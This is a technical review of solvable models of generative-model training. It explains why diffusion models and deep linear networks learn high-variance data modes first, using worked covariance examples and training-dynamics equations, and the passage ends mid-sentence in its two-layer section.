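# What Generative Models Learn First: Evidence from Solvable Models of Training

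## Background: data modes, generative models and the order of learning

A generative model is a computer program that produces new examples resembling the data it was trained on, such as new face images after training on photographs of faces. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual framing, in which the data come from an unknown probability distribution and training adjusts a neural network until its samples appear to come from the same distribution. Matching a distribution is harder than producing a single good example. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) illustrates this with a distribution that has two equally likely peaks, where an optimiser may return either peak but a sampler has to visit both equally often.

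A researcher can stop training a generative model after any step and draw samples from it. The distribution of those samples is the learned distribution at that step. Partway through training, the model typically reproduces some features of the data well and others badly, and a body of theory tries to explain which features the model learns first. Much of this theory relies on solvable models, which are networks and data distributions simple enough that equations describe the whole course of training exactly or nearly exactly. The theory covers several families of model, including diffusion models, Boltzmann machines, autoencoders and adversarial networks, and describes the data in all of them with the same few tools from linear algebra.

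### Mean, covariance and modes

As an example, suppose a dataset contains four two-pixel images with brightness values (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). The mean is the average image, (5, 5). Subtracting it leaves the deviations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance of a pixel is its average squared deviation, which is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 for both pixels. The covariance of the two pixels is the average product of their deviations, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the pixels tend to brighten and darken together. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variances and the covariance, and its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5).

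An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so (1, 1), which represents overall brightness, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so (1, −1), which represents the contrast between the pixels, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is also the variance of the data along its eigenvector. Brightness therefore accounts for nine tenths of the variation in this dataset, although the two pixels individually have equal variance.

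Each eigenvector of the data covariance matrix is a mode, and its eigenvalue, λ, is the mode variance. (Statisticians also use "mode" for a peak of a distribution, like the two in Lu's example, but "cluster" is less ambiguous for those.) Coordinates along different modes are uncorrelated, so a theory can often treat a dataset with thousands of dimensions one mode at a time. However, the mean and covariance contain information only about single pixels and pairs of pixels. They determine a Gaussian distribution completely, but very different datasets can share them.

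### The modes of images

The same calculation works on photographs. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, treated a 256 × 256 image as a list of 65,536 numbers, subtracted the average face and computed the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvector, or "eigenface", is an image that resembles a blurred face. It departs from uniform grey wherever the training faces differ, and it need not match a nameable part such as an eye or a nose. They cite an earlier study by Sirovich and Kirby in which about 40 eigenfaces reproduced 115 cropped faces with pixel errors of roughly 2%. Those photographs were of white men under controlled conditions, and so varied less than faces in general.

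Wang and Pehlevan (2025) note in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* that the leading modes of face datasets carry coarse shape and the trailing modes carry fine texture. In *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, Wang and Vastola (2023) list head orientation and skin colour as high-variance features, and glasses and hair texture as low-variance ones.

Variance drops steeply from the leading modes to the trailing ones. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, computed the eigenvalues for CelebA, a large set of face photographs, and for small patches of ImageNet photographs. In both, the sorted eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law, with the variance of the k-th mode proportional to k raised to some negative power. By contrast, individual pixels have comparable variances across the whole image,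 as in the two-pixel example.

A related power law holds for spatial frequency, the number of times brightness rises and falls across an image. Low frequencies make up large shapes, and high frequencies make up edges and texture. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of each frequency, and the power at frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f^α, with α often near 2. At α = 2, a tenfold rise in frequency reduces power a hundredfold. In *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024), Dieleman fitted an exponent of 2.454 to a set of ordinary photographs and tentatively attributed the excess over 2 to the smooth surfaces and straight edges of man-made objects.

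The two exponents are not interchangeable, as *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) states explicitly. If image statistics are the same at every position, the modes are Fourier waves. A two-dimensional image has about f² waves with frequency below f, so a mode's rank k grows as f². Power that falls as 1/f² therefore corresponds to mode variance that falls only as 1/k.

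### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, and its training begins by adding some. Take a clean image x₀ and form

x = x₀ + σz,

where z is independent standard Gaussian noise in every pixel and σ is the noise level. This adds σ² to the variance along every mode. At σ = 1 the two-pixel variances of 9 and 1 become 10 and 2. At σ = 100 they become 10,009 and 10,001, and hardly anything of the data's shape remains.

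The network, or denoiser, receives the noisy image and the noise level and returns an estimate D(x; σ) of the clean image. Training minimises its squared error,

L(σ) = E ‖D(x₀ + σz; σ) − x₀‖²,

where E stands for the average over clean images and noise. The full loss adds up these terms over all noise levels, with weights that the designer chooses. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and the denoiser with the lowest possible loss returns their average, weighted by how probable each is. For Gaussian data this has a simple form. The ideal denoiser keeps the mean and multiplies the deviation along each mode by λ/(λ + σ²). With mode variances of 9 and 1, the factors are 0.9 and 0.5 at σ = 1, and 0.5 and 0.1 at σ = 3. A mode whose variance is well above σ² passes through almost intact, while one far below it nearly vanishes from the estimate.

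Generation needs one more quantity, the score. If p(x; σ) is the probability density of images at noise level σ, the score is the gradient of its logarithm, the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable fastest. An identity that carries the statistician Tweedie's name connects it to the denoiser:

score = (D(x; σ) − x)/σ².

The score thus points from the noisy image towards its denoised version, and a network that learns to denoise also learns the score. Lu gives a full proof.

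To produce a sample, the program draws pure Gaussian noise at some large σ and then lowers σ gradually to nearly zero, changing the image according to

dx/dσ = −σ × score = (x − D(x; σ))/σ.

Each small reduction in σ moves the image a little towards the denoiser's current estimate. This is the probability-flow equation in the form that Wang and Pehlevan use; other samplers also add fresh noise during sampling. With the ideal Gaussian denoiser, the equation can be solved exactly, and the deviation along each mode shrinks in proportion to √(λ + σ²). Noise that starts at σ = 100, with a variance of 10,000 in every direction, ends with variances of 8.99 and 1.00 along the two-pixel modes, close to the true 9 and 1.

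### Following the learned distribution through training

The ideal denoiser is where training might end up. To study how a network gets there, theorists usually replace gradient descent, which changes the weights in small discrete steps, with gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small. If θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, η for the learning rate and τ for training time, gradient flow is the differential equation

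dθ/dτ = −η ∇L(θ).

For a single weight w with loss a(w − w*)², the distance from the best value w* shrinks as e^(−2ηaτ), so the weight learns faster when the loss is steeper. Practical training differs from this idealisation in several ways, notably in using a random batch of examples at each step.

Training time τ and noise level σ are separate variables. At any τ one can freeze the weights, run the generation process from high noise down to almost none, and collect finished samples. Wang and Pehlevan turn this into a measurement. They compute the covariance matrix of the training data once and find its eigenvectors uₖ, scaled to length one. At chosen checkpoints during training they generate a batch of images, compute the covariance matrix Σ̃ of that batch, and take

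generated variance along mode k = uₖᵀ Σ̃ uₖ,

which is simply how much the model's own images vary in that direction. Suppose a two-pixel model at some checkpoint yields a covariance matrix with rows (5.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 5.5). Its generated variance is 8 along the brightness mode, against a target of 9, and 3 along the contrast mode, against a target of 1. Brightness is nearly right. Contrast still varies three times too much, and in a real image an excess of that kind in the trailing modes would look like grain.

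Repeating this at many checkpoints gives a curve for each mode, and the emergence time is the training time at which the curve passes a chosen point between its initial and final values. The emergence time therefore depends on the point chosen. For example, a mode whose generated variance climbs from 4 to 9 reaches the harmonic mean of the two, about 5.5, somewhat earlier than the geometric mean, 6. In their image experiments, Wang and Pehlevan use the geometric mean and leave out modes that begin between half and twice their target variance, because the crossing times of these modes are unreliable.

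Generated variance is a partial test. A model could match the variance of every mode and still produce featureless Gaussian blur, because the measurement depends only on pairs of pixels. Images with the right mode variances could also have correlations between modes that the data lack, so the off-diagonal terms uⱼᵀ Σ̃ uₖ need checking too.

### Three meanings of "first"

Claims about what a model learns "first" can refer to training time, the number of training examples, or the steps a trained model takes to generate an image. In simple cases, large-variance directions come first in all three senses, which is probably why people conflate them.

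The training-time claim is about what a model learns as training time τ grows and the dataset stays fixed. In the linear diffusion models that Wang and Pehlevan solve, for example, the time to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its variance. Faster learning of high-variance modes is usually called spectral bias. It differs from frequency bias, which is faster learning of slowly varying functions.

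A claim about examples compares models given different amounts of data, and it can hold even when there is no training time. Maillard and Goldt study a generator that computes a covariance matrix from its n examples and samples from the matching Gaussian, without gradient descent. They fitted it to separate subsets of CelebA and found that the leading modes of the fitted models agree closely even when n is small, because low-frequency modes have such large variance. More complicated statistics can need far more data. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) analyse a simple denoiser that needs a number of examples proportional to the data dimension d to learn pairwise statistics, but at least on the order of d³ to learn the fourth cumulant, a measure of four-way dependence that is zero for Gaussian data. For d = 100, that means hundreds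 of examples versus millions, up to constants, although the requirement drops back to linear when the two kinds of statistic share a correlated underlying structure. The distinction between number of examples and training time matters a good deal when a network sees a fixed dataset many times, but it fades when every training step uses new examples, because the two then rise together.

Diffusion models also follow an order within a single act of generation, tending to settle an image's layout early and its detail late. Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, traced this to the power-law spectrum of images. Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies, whereas images have little power at high ones, so rising noise hides fine detail first and large shapes last. Generation reverses this process and recovers the large shapes first. Wang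 and Vastola give an equivalent account in terms of modes, in which a feature appears in the denoiser's estimate of the final image at about the time the noise variance falls to that feature's variance. For the two-pixel data, brightness appears at around σ = 3 and contrast at around σ = 1. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) compared a trained model's intermediate estimates with its final output, one frequency band at a time, and found that low frequencies resolve early while the highest are complete only at the very end. Confusingly, the paper also calls this generation order "spectral bias".

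The coarse-to-fine order depends on both the data and the noise. Dieleman found that it should not carry over to audio waveforms, because the average spectrum of speech and music peaks at around 300–400 Hz instead of falling steadily. Noise still hides the weakest frequencies first, but in audio these are not simply the highest ones. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) changed the noise so that every frequency loses its signal at the same rate. The altered model no longer generated coarse structure before fine detail, and it did about as well as the ordinary model on standard image benchmarks.

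Sampling can produce coarse structure before fine regardless of the order in which a network learned them, so the sampling order alone is not evidence about training. The ideal Gaussian denoiser, which is computed from a formula without training, also generates coarse structure first. So would a trained network that had learned all its modes at the same rate. Wang and Pehlevan also distinguish their question about training from the earlier work of Rissanen and colleagues and of Dieleman, which concerns sampling after training. Finding out what a network learns early requires comparing finished samples from successive training checkpoints, each denoised to a low noise level.

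## Deep linear networks and the case for studying training trajectories

Many predictions about what those checkpoints should contain are based on equations for a network that is not a generative model. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply between layers. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices together gives a single matrix, so a deep linear network can compute only what a one-layer network can. However, it learns differently during training, and Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for that learning exactly in the two-layer case.

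### Training a two-layer linear network

The network turns an input x into a prediction W₂W₁x, and training reduces the squared error between the prediction and a target y. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The data then affect training only through the input–output correlation matrix C = E[yxᵀ]. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes C as a sum,

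C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term links an input direction v to an output direction u with strength s. If the inputs identify living things and the targets list their properties, one term might link the difference between animals and plants to moving versus having roots.

Saxe and colleagues call these terms modes, but this report calls them associations to avoid confusion with the modes of a covariance matrix. The two are closely related. When every training item has its own input unit, the vectors u are the eigenvectors of the targets' covariance matrix, computed without subtracting the mean, and each s² is proportional to the variance along its u.

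Suppose that the weights start small and aligned, so that each association has its own path through the hidden layer and the paths do not interfere. Let p be the first-layer weight on one path and q the second-layer weight. This path contributes ½(s − pq)² to the loss. With time in units of 1/η, gradient flow gives

dp/dτ = q(s − pq) and dq/dτ = p(s − pq).

The quantity of interest is a = pq, the strength that the network has learned so far. By the product rule, da/dτ = (p² + q²)(s − a). If p and q start equal they stay equal, so p² = q² = a and

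da/dτ = 2a(s − a).

The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a appears because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weight in the other layer, so learning is slow while both weights are small. From a starting value a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

a(τ) = s e^(2sτ) / (e^(2sτ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Setting a = 0.9s gives the emergence time at the 90% point:

τ₉₀ = (1/2s) ln[9(s − a₀)/a₀].

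The table gives times for three strengths, all starting from 0.001. The last column is for a one-layer network trained on the same data.

| Strength s | Two layers, time to 10% | Two layers, time to 90% | One layer, time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.45 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 4.55 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 4.02 | 8.41 | 2.30 |

In the two-layer network, halving an association's strength s nearly doubles the time it takes to reach 90%. The time would double exactly if a₀ were the same fraction of s in each case. At τ = 2.45, when the association of strength 2 reaches 90%, those of strength 1 and 0.5 are at 12% and 2%. Smaller starting weights make the steps sharper. For s = 1, starting at one millionth increases the time to reach 10% from 2.35 units to 5.8, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units.

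The one-layer network follows db/dτ = s − b, where b is its learned strength. The gap between b and s shrinks by the same fraction per unit of time for every association, so the network learns them all together. The ordering in this example therefore comes from depth. The one-layer denoisers that Wang and Pehlevan solve do learn in order, but only because noisy images are not whitened.

Aligned starting weights are artificial. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks with small random starting weights, which they trained on 32 items with 1,000 features each. The sigmoid remained a reasonable approximation, even for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, although competition between associations delayed learning. Saxe and colleagues caution that the agreement with the nonlinear network is "likely to be problem dependent".

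*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applied the solution to how children acquire concepts. In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network had learned to separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Saxe and colleagues generated data from a family tree and showed that broader distinctions have larger singular values. A deep linear network must therefore learn the broader distinctions earlier, which is the same order as in the simulation.

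### What a trajectory can reveal

The one-layer and two-layer networks have quite different learning curves but compute the same function at the end of training, so testing their final outputs cannot distinguish them. The end of training is even less informative for diffusion models, because a denoiser flexible enough to minimise its loss exactly on a finite dataset will reproduce the training images, whatever its architecture. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) urge researchers to shift their focus from why diffusion models avoid memorisation to what they learn before it begins.

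Predictions about learning order are also easy to refute in generative models. A dataset's covariance matrix can be computed before training, and a given theory can use its eigenvalues to predict which modes will emerge first and roughly how far apart in time. A looser claim, such as that networks learn simple features first, is harder to refute because researchers can decide afterwards which features were simple. The prediction that modes emerge in order of variance has already failed in one case, when Wang and Pehlevan found that convolutional U-Nets, a common design for image denoisers, learn many modes almost simultaneously.

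Samples also have the same form as the data, so we can apply the covariance calculation that produced the modes directly to a generative model's samples. To follow their nonlinear network, Saxe and colleagues had to compute its input–output correlations repeatedly and project them onto the known associations.

Measuring the denoising loss does not fully replace evaluating samples. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for when to stop training in a solvable model. When sampling also stopped early, with some noise remaining, a rule that led to a higher denoising error could produce a distribution slightly closer to the true one.

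If a network learns some associations before others, stopping training early should also produce particular errors. Saxe and colleagues (2018) use a dataset of four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary. The associations then have strengths of 2.65 for the property common to all four, 1.73 for the animal–plant distinction, and 1 for the canary–salmon distinction.

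The network's estimate that a salmon can fly is the sum of these three associations' contributions, which end training at +0.25, +0.25 and −0.5. The negative contribution comes from the canary–salmon distinction, which the network learns last because it is the weakest of the three. With a₀ = 0.001, the estimate climbs to about 0.38 at τ = 2.6 and then falls back to zero. Stopping training at the peak would leave a network that partly attributes flight to salmon, although no training example does. Saxe and colleagues prove that a one-layer network never goes through such a phase.

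Wang and Pehlevan suggest that badly drawn finger joints and letter strokes in generated images have a similar origin. These are low-variance details, and the modes that carry them may have had too little training. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is more specific than the general expectation that an undertrained model will produce worse images.

### Are linear networks too simple?

Practical denoisers are nonlinear, and a linear denoiser started from Gaussian noise can generate only Gaussian samples. An exact solution for linear networks would be of little use if practical denoisers behaved nothing like them.

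At high noise, trained denoisers are close to linear. In *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application*, Wang and Vastola (2023) examined pre-trained models of small photographs (CIFAR-10), human faces (FFHQ) and animal faces (AFHQ). They compared each network's score with the score of a Gaussian that has its dataset's mean and covariance. Sampling in these models starts at σ = 80, and at most noise levels, those above σ = 1.08, the Gaussian score explained more than 99% of the variance in the network's score.

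Wang and Vastola then ran the network and the Gaussian formula from the same initial noise. Their intermediate images stayed close until about σ = 1.92 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 4.37 for the two face datasets. The Gaussian formula predicted layout and shading well, but edges less well.

The approximation is good enough to save computation. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, replaced the early sampling steps with the Gaussian formula. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of network evaluations from 35 to 25 and slightly improved image quality, lowering the Fréchet Inception Distance (a standard measure of mismatch with real images, where lower is better) from 1.958 to 1.934. On human faces, however, cutting the evaluations from 79 to 55 raised the distance from 2.464 to 2.841.

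In *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, Li, Dai and Qu (2024) trained linear models to imitate a face denoiser at ten noise levels and measured the root-mean-square difference per pixel between the two outputs. The difference was below 0.05 for noise levels σ between 20 and 80. The denoiser was clearly nonlinear for σ between 0.1 and 20, where most of the realistic image content forms.

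Below σ = 0.1 the difference fell under 0.05 again, but this is weak evidence of linearity because an image with so little noise needs hardly any correction, so the denoiser nearly copies its input. At every noise level, the best linear imitation was very close to the ideal Gaussian denoiser.

The choice of measure explains most of the apparent conflict between linear behaviour down to about σ = 1 and clear nonlinearity from σ = 20 downwards. The score mostly points back along the added noise and has a size of roughly 1/σ per pixel. An error of e per pixel in the denoised image changes the score by e/σ², so the unexplained fraction of the score is about (e/σ)². At σ = 4, an error of 0.4 per pixel leaves only 1% of the score unexplained, but that error is eight times the 0.05 that Li and colleagues found at high noise. A Gaussian can therefore account for nearly all of the score while missing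 much of what makes an image recognisable.

Wang and Vastola's test points were also pure noise of size σ rather than noisy images, so at low σ they were far from what a sampler encounters. Their comparison of sampling paths is the stricter test. At lower noise, mixtures of many Gaussian clusters gave a better fit, although on CIFAR-10 the fit worsened again beyond about 100 clusters.

The resemblance also depends on how much data the network was trained on. Li and colleagues found it in models trained on 35,000 or 70,000 faces, which generate new images. The Gaussian denoiser and the best linear imitation were both considerably worse approximations of models trained on 1,094 or 68 faces, which memorise their training images.

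Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues give one theoretical reason for near-linear behaviour. Very wide networks can train in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move and the network behaves like a fixed kernel method, predicting from weighted similarities to the training examples. In high dimensions, independent examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, which makes the similarity function almost linear. With about as many examples as dimensions, a lazily trained denoiser generates a distribution that approaches a Gaussian as the dimension grows. Practical image models do better than this, which Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues attribute to features learned during training, architectural structure, or data with few underlying dimensions.

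### Resemblance during training

A near-linear score at the end of training is poor evidence about how training proceeded. At very high noise, the ideal score is nearly linear for any dataset, because bounded data with enough noise added is approximately Gaussian. Any network that trains well will therefore end up with a nearly linear score at that noise level. Linearity also doesn't determine how training proceeds, since the one-layer and two-layer networks above are both exactly linear throughout training, but only the two-layer network learns its associations in order.

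Wang and Vastola therefore trained networks from scratch and compared their scores with several reference scores during training. At σ ≤ 1.5, the distance to the Gaussian score first shrank and then grew slightly, while the distance to the exact score of the training set fell steadily. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the networks matched a single Gaussian first and then mixtures of two and five clusters. Li and colleagues likewise found that heavily overparameterised models pass through a near-Gaussian phase before they memorise. Bardone and colleagues found that a U-Net relied only on pairwise correlations for roughly its first 1,000 training steps.

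These experiments support the linear theory much better than any comparison of finished networks does. But they compare whole scores or losses, and a network could approach the Gaussian score by learning every mode at once. Testing the order in which a network learns the modes of the covariance requires a separate curve for each mode.

### Spectral bias and frequency bias

The term "spectral bias" can confuse the explanation of an observed learning order, because many researchers use it for an effect that has nothing to do with the variance of the data. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a function of one variable, made up of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves before the higher-frequency ones, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times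 the amplitude of the lowest, so amplitude did not determine the order. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that the time to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k².

Frequency here means how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes, not the spatial frequency of an image. In a linear denoiser, the output along each mode is a straight-line function of the input, whether the mode carries broad shading or fine grain. Frequency bias therefore does not explain why such a denoiser would learn shading before grain, but a difference in variance does.

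Both effects rank patterns by eigenvalue, which may be why they share a name. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines frequency bias by splitting the network's error into eigenfunctions, which are patterns in the function the network computes. Spectral bias ranks data modes, which are patterns in the images.

Frequency bias may still help explain why networks approach a Gaussian score before a more complicated one. Wang and Vastola propose this because, at low noise, the Gaussian score varies more smoothly with the image than a mixture's score does. On this account, frequency bias explains why networks learn linear structure before nonlinear structure, and mode variance determines the order in which they learn the linear modes.

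The effects of frequency bias and data variance are hard to separate in photographs. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found that the frequency bias of image classifiers is sensitive to the low spatial frequencies that dominate natural images. Gaussian data provide a cleaner test because their ideal denoiser is linear. The modes of the data differ in variance, but the function to learn is a straight line along each of them. If a network still learns the modes in a consistent order, frequency bias is an unlikely cause.

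## Linear diffusion models: high-variance directions are learned first

Wang and Pehlevan solve the training of linear denoisers exactly and then solve the generation process as well, so their equations give the distribution of the model's samples at every moment of training. Their denoiser has the form

D(x; σ) = Wx + b,

with a separate weight matrix W and bias vector b for each noise level σ. Practical diffusion models use one set of weights for all noise levels. Separate weights turn each noise level into its own regression problem, and gradient flow then minimises the exact average loss over data and noise.

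### Gaussian equivalence and ridge regression

The loss is the average of ‖W(x₀ + σz) + b − x₀‖². Multiplying out the square produces terms that contain at most two pixel values, and the averages of such terms depend only on the data's mean and covariance. A linear denoiser therefore has the same loss and gradients on any two datasets with the same mean and covariance, and from the same starting weights it follows the same path on both. Wang and Pehlevan call this Gaussian equivalence. Replacing a set of photographs with its Gaussian clone, a dataset drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, would not change training.

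A linear denoiser can learn only the mean and covariance of its training data. The four two-pixel images from the earlier example are four isolated points, but even a fully trained linear denoiser turns noise into a smooth oval cloud with variances of 9 and 1. The covariance it learns is that of the training set, which may differ from that of the wider population. Merger and Goldt (2025) analyse this difference in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*.

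Noise affects the loss in a simple way. The error splits into Wx₀ + b − x₀, which involves only the clean image, and σWz, which involves only the noise. Since the noise is independent of the image and averages to zero, the product of the two parts averages to zero too, leaving

L(σ) = E‖Wx₀ + b − x₀‖² + σ²‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The first term rewards copying the clean image, and W equal to the identity matrix would reduce it to zero. The second term penalises large weights. Statisticians know this combination as ridge regression, and σ² is the strength of the penalty.

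Now suppose that the data have zero mean and that W has the data modes as its eigenvectors. Let w be the factor by which W multiplies the image's component along a mode of variance λ. That mode contributes

λ(1 − w)² + σ²w²

to the loss. The λ term measures the signal that the denoiser throws away, and the σ² term measures the noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise,

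w* = λ/(λ + σ²),

which is the factor in the ideal Gaussian denoiser. Even at this optimum a loss of σ²λ/(λ + σ²) remains, which no linear denoiser can avoid.

The penalty is the same for all modes because the noise has the same variance in every direction. If the noise had variance cσ² along one mode, the penalty there would be cσ²w². *Learning What Matters* (2025) proposes varying the noise variance across directions to control which modes a diffusion model learns best.

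### How fast each mode converges

Gradient flow moves w down the slope of the mode's loss, so

dw/dτ = 2η[λ − (σ² + λ)w] = 2η(σ² + λ)(w* − w).

The gap between w and w* therefore shrinks as e^(−2η(σ² + λ)τ). The rate is proportional to σ² + λ, the total variance of the noisy input along the mode, because a given error in w raises the loss more where the input varies more. If the grain in a set of images varied more than the shading, the denoiser would learn the grain first.

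The table gives the time for the gap to shrink to 1% of its initial size, with 2η = 1.

| Mode variance λ | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 4.2 | 0.046 |

At σ = 0.1, the weakest mode takes 91 times as long to learn as the strongest. At σ = 1 it takes 10 times as long, and at σ = 10 it takes about 10% longer. More noise narrows the gap because it adds the same σ² to every mode's rate.

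A higher learning rate does not solve the problem. In ordinary gradient descent, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η(σ² + λ), so the gap grows if 2η(σ² + λ) exceeds 2. With these three modes and σ = 0.1, the strongest mode limits 2η to about 0.2. Even at that limit, the mode with variance 0.1 needs more than 200 steps to come within 1% of its target.

EDM, a widely used training recipe that Wang and Pehlevan follow in their experiments, rescales the network's input and output and gives different weights to different noise levels. For a linear denoiser, these changes multiply the rates of all modes at a given noise level by the same factor, so they change how fast noise levels train relative to one another but not the order in which modes are learned within each level. Training the network to predict the noise instead of the clean image doesn't change the order either, because the rate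 depends on the variance of the input and not on the target.

The same rate appears in some nonlinear models. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies very wide networks in the lazy regime, with a noising process that shrinks the image by a factor e^(−t) and adds noise of variance Δ. The leading eigenvalues that set the networks' learning speeds are proportional to e^(−2t)λ + Δ, which is λ + σ² after rescaling. In the lazy model of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, early training also separates along the directions of the covariance, but the model has to learn two coupled quantities in each direction, one for the signal and one for the noise.

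### From weights to samples

A researcher looking at samples sees the combined effect of the weights at all noise levels. With a linear denoiser, the probability-flow equation for an image's component c along a mode becomes dc/dσ = (1 − w)c/σ. If V is the variance of that component over many samples, then

d ln V / d ln σ = 2(1 − w).

As the noise level falls, the variance of a sample shrinks in proportion to σ² when w = 0 and stays constant when w = 1. The optimal weight rises from near 0 to near 1 as σ² falls past λ, so the variance falls with the noise until it reaches about λ and then stops falling.

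When w = w*, the right-hand side is 2σ²/(λ + σ²). Integrating it gives the earlier result for the ideal denoiser, in which V falls in proportion to λ + σ² and ends close to λ. Wang and Pehlevan start generation at noise level σ_T = 80 and stop at σ₀ = 0.002.

This calculation treats each mode separately, which is valid only if the weight matrices at different noise levels commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Symmetric matrices commute when they share the same eigenvectors, and each step of generation then stretches or shrinks each mode independently. If the denoiser instead mixed some brightness into contrast at one noise level and some contrast into brightness at another, the final image would depend on the order of the steps, and there would generally be no simple formula for it.

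The optimal matrices commute because they all have the data modes as eigenvectors. During training, the matrices commute if they start aligned with the data modes. The gradient contains only W, the data covariance and the identity matrix, so gradient flow preserves this alignment. Linear convolutional denoisers commute by construction.

For partly trained weights, Wang and Pehlevan obtain an exact but cumbersome formula for the generated variance. A rough version is easier to interpret. Suppose the weights start at zero. At noise levels well below √λ, a weight at training time τ is about 1 − r, where r = e^(−2ηλτ) is the fraction still to be learned. The variance should stop falling there, but it goes on shrinking in proportion to σ^(2r) until generation ends. The result is

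V ≈ λ(σ₀²/λ)^r.

At the start of training, r = 1 and V = σ₀², which is close to zero. As r falls towards zero, V rises towards λ. Because r is an exponent, the generated variance V follows a sigmoidal curve, even though the weights start approaching their targets immediately. It stays near zero at first, then rises steeply and levels off.

Small errors in the weights also have large effects on the samples. If λ = 1 and the weights at all low noise levels are 10% too small, then r = 0.1 and the generated variance is only 0.29. The effect is large because the sampler accumulates the error as σ falls by a factor of 500, whereas an error of a few percent at a single noise level would hardly matter.

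### The inverse-variance law

In the rough formula, training time appears only in the product λτ, and the remaining factor σ₀²/λ affects the timing only logarithmically. Emergence time therefore scales roughly as 1/λ, which is the inverse-variance law. A mode with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to emerge.

The law holds for samples even though the weights for different modes converge at more similar rates under heavy noise. Generating the right variance along a mode requires accurate weights at noise levels where σ² is below λ, and those weights converge at a rate of about 2ηλ. The weights at higher noise levels converge sooner, so they don't limit how quickly the mode is learned.

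The exact formula gives the following emergence times under four definitions of emergence, with 2η = 1 and weights that start at zero. The harmonic and geometric means are of a mode's initial and final generated variance.

| Mode variance λ | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | 50% of final variance | 90% of final variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0038 | 0.063 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.62 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
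| 0.1 | 0.53 | 6.0 | 25 | 43 |

In every column, emergence time is close to inversely proportional to λ, with fitted exponents between 0.96 and 1.07. The definition of emergence hardly affects this scaling, but it changes the times by a factor of about 100. Wang and Pehlevan use the harmonic and geometric means of the initial and target variances as thresholds. For λ = 1, the initial variance is 0.000004, so the harmonic mean is about 0.000008 and the geometric mean is 0.002. When the variance starts this low, both criteria are met as a mode begins to grow, long before it looks right in a sample.

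The training loss is a poor guide to any of these times. At σ = 0.1 and τ = 4.6, training has removed 99.7% of the three-mode denoiser's reducible loss, but the generated variance along the weakest mode is still only about 0.3% of its target. The loss measures squared error in pixel values, so a mode with little variance contributes little to it.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, gives very different results. For Gaussians with the same mean and the same modes, each mode contributes ½(ρ − ln ρ − 1), where ρ is the ratio of its generated variance to its true variance. Modes with the same ρ contribute equally, whatever their variance. At τ = 4.6, the weakest mode contributes about 2.5, and the mode with λ = 1 contributes about 0.0025.

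### Two layers

A second layer adds the effect that Saxe and colleagues found, in which a small weight in one layer slows learning in the other. Wang and Pehlevan study the denoiser D(x; σ) = PPᵀx, whose two layers share the matrix P. For zero-mean data and aligned starting weights, the overall weight along a mode follows

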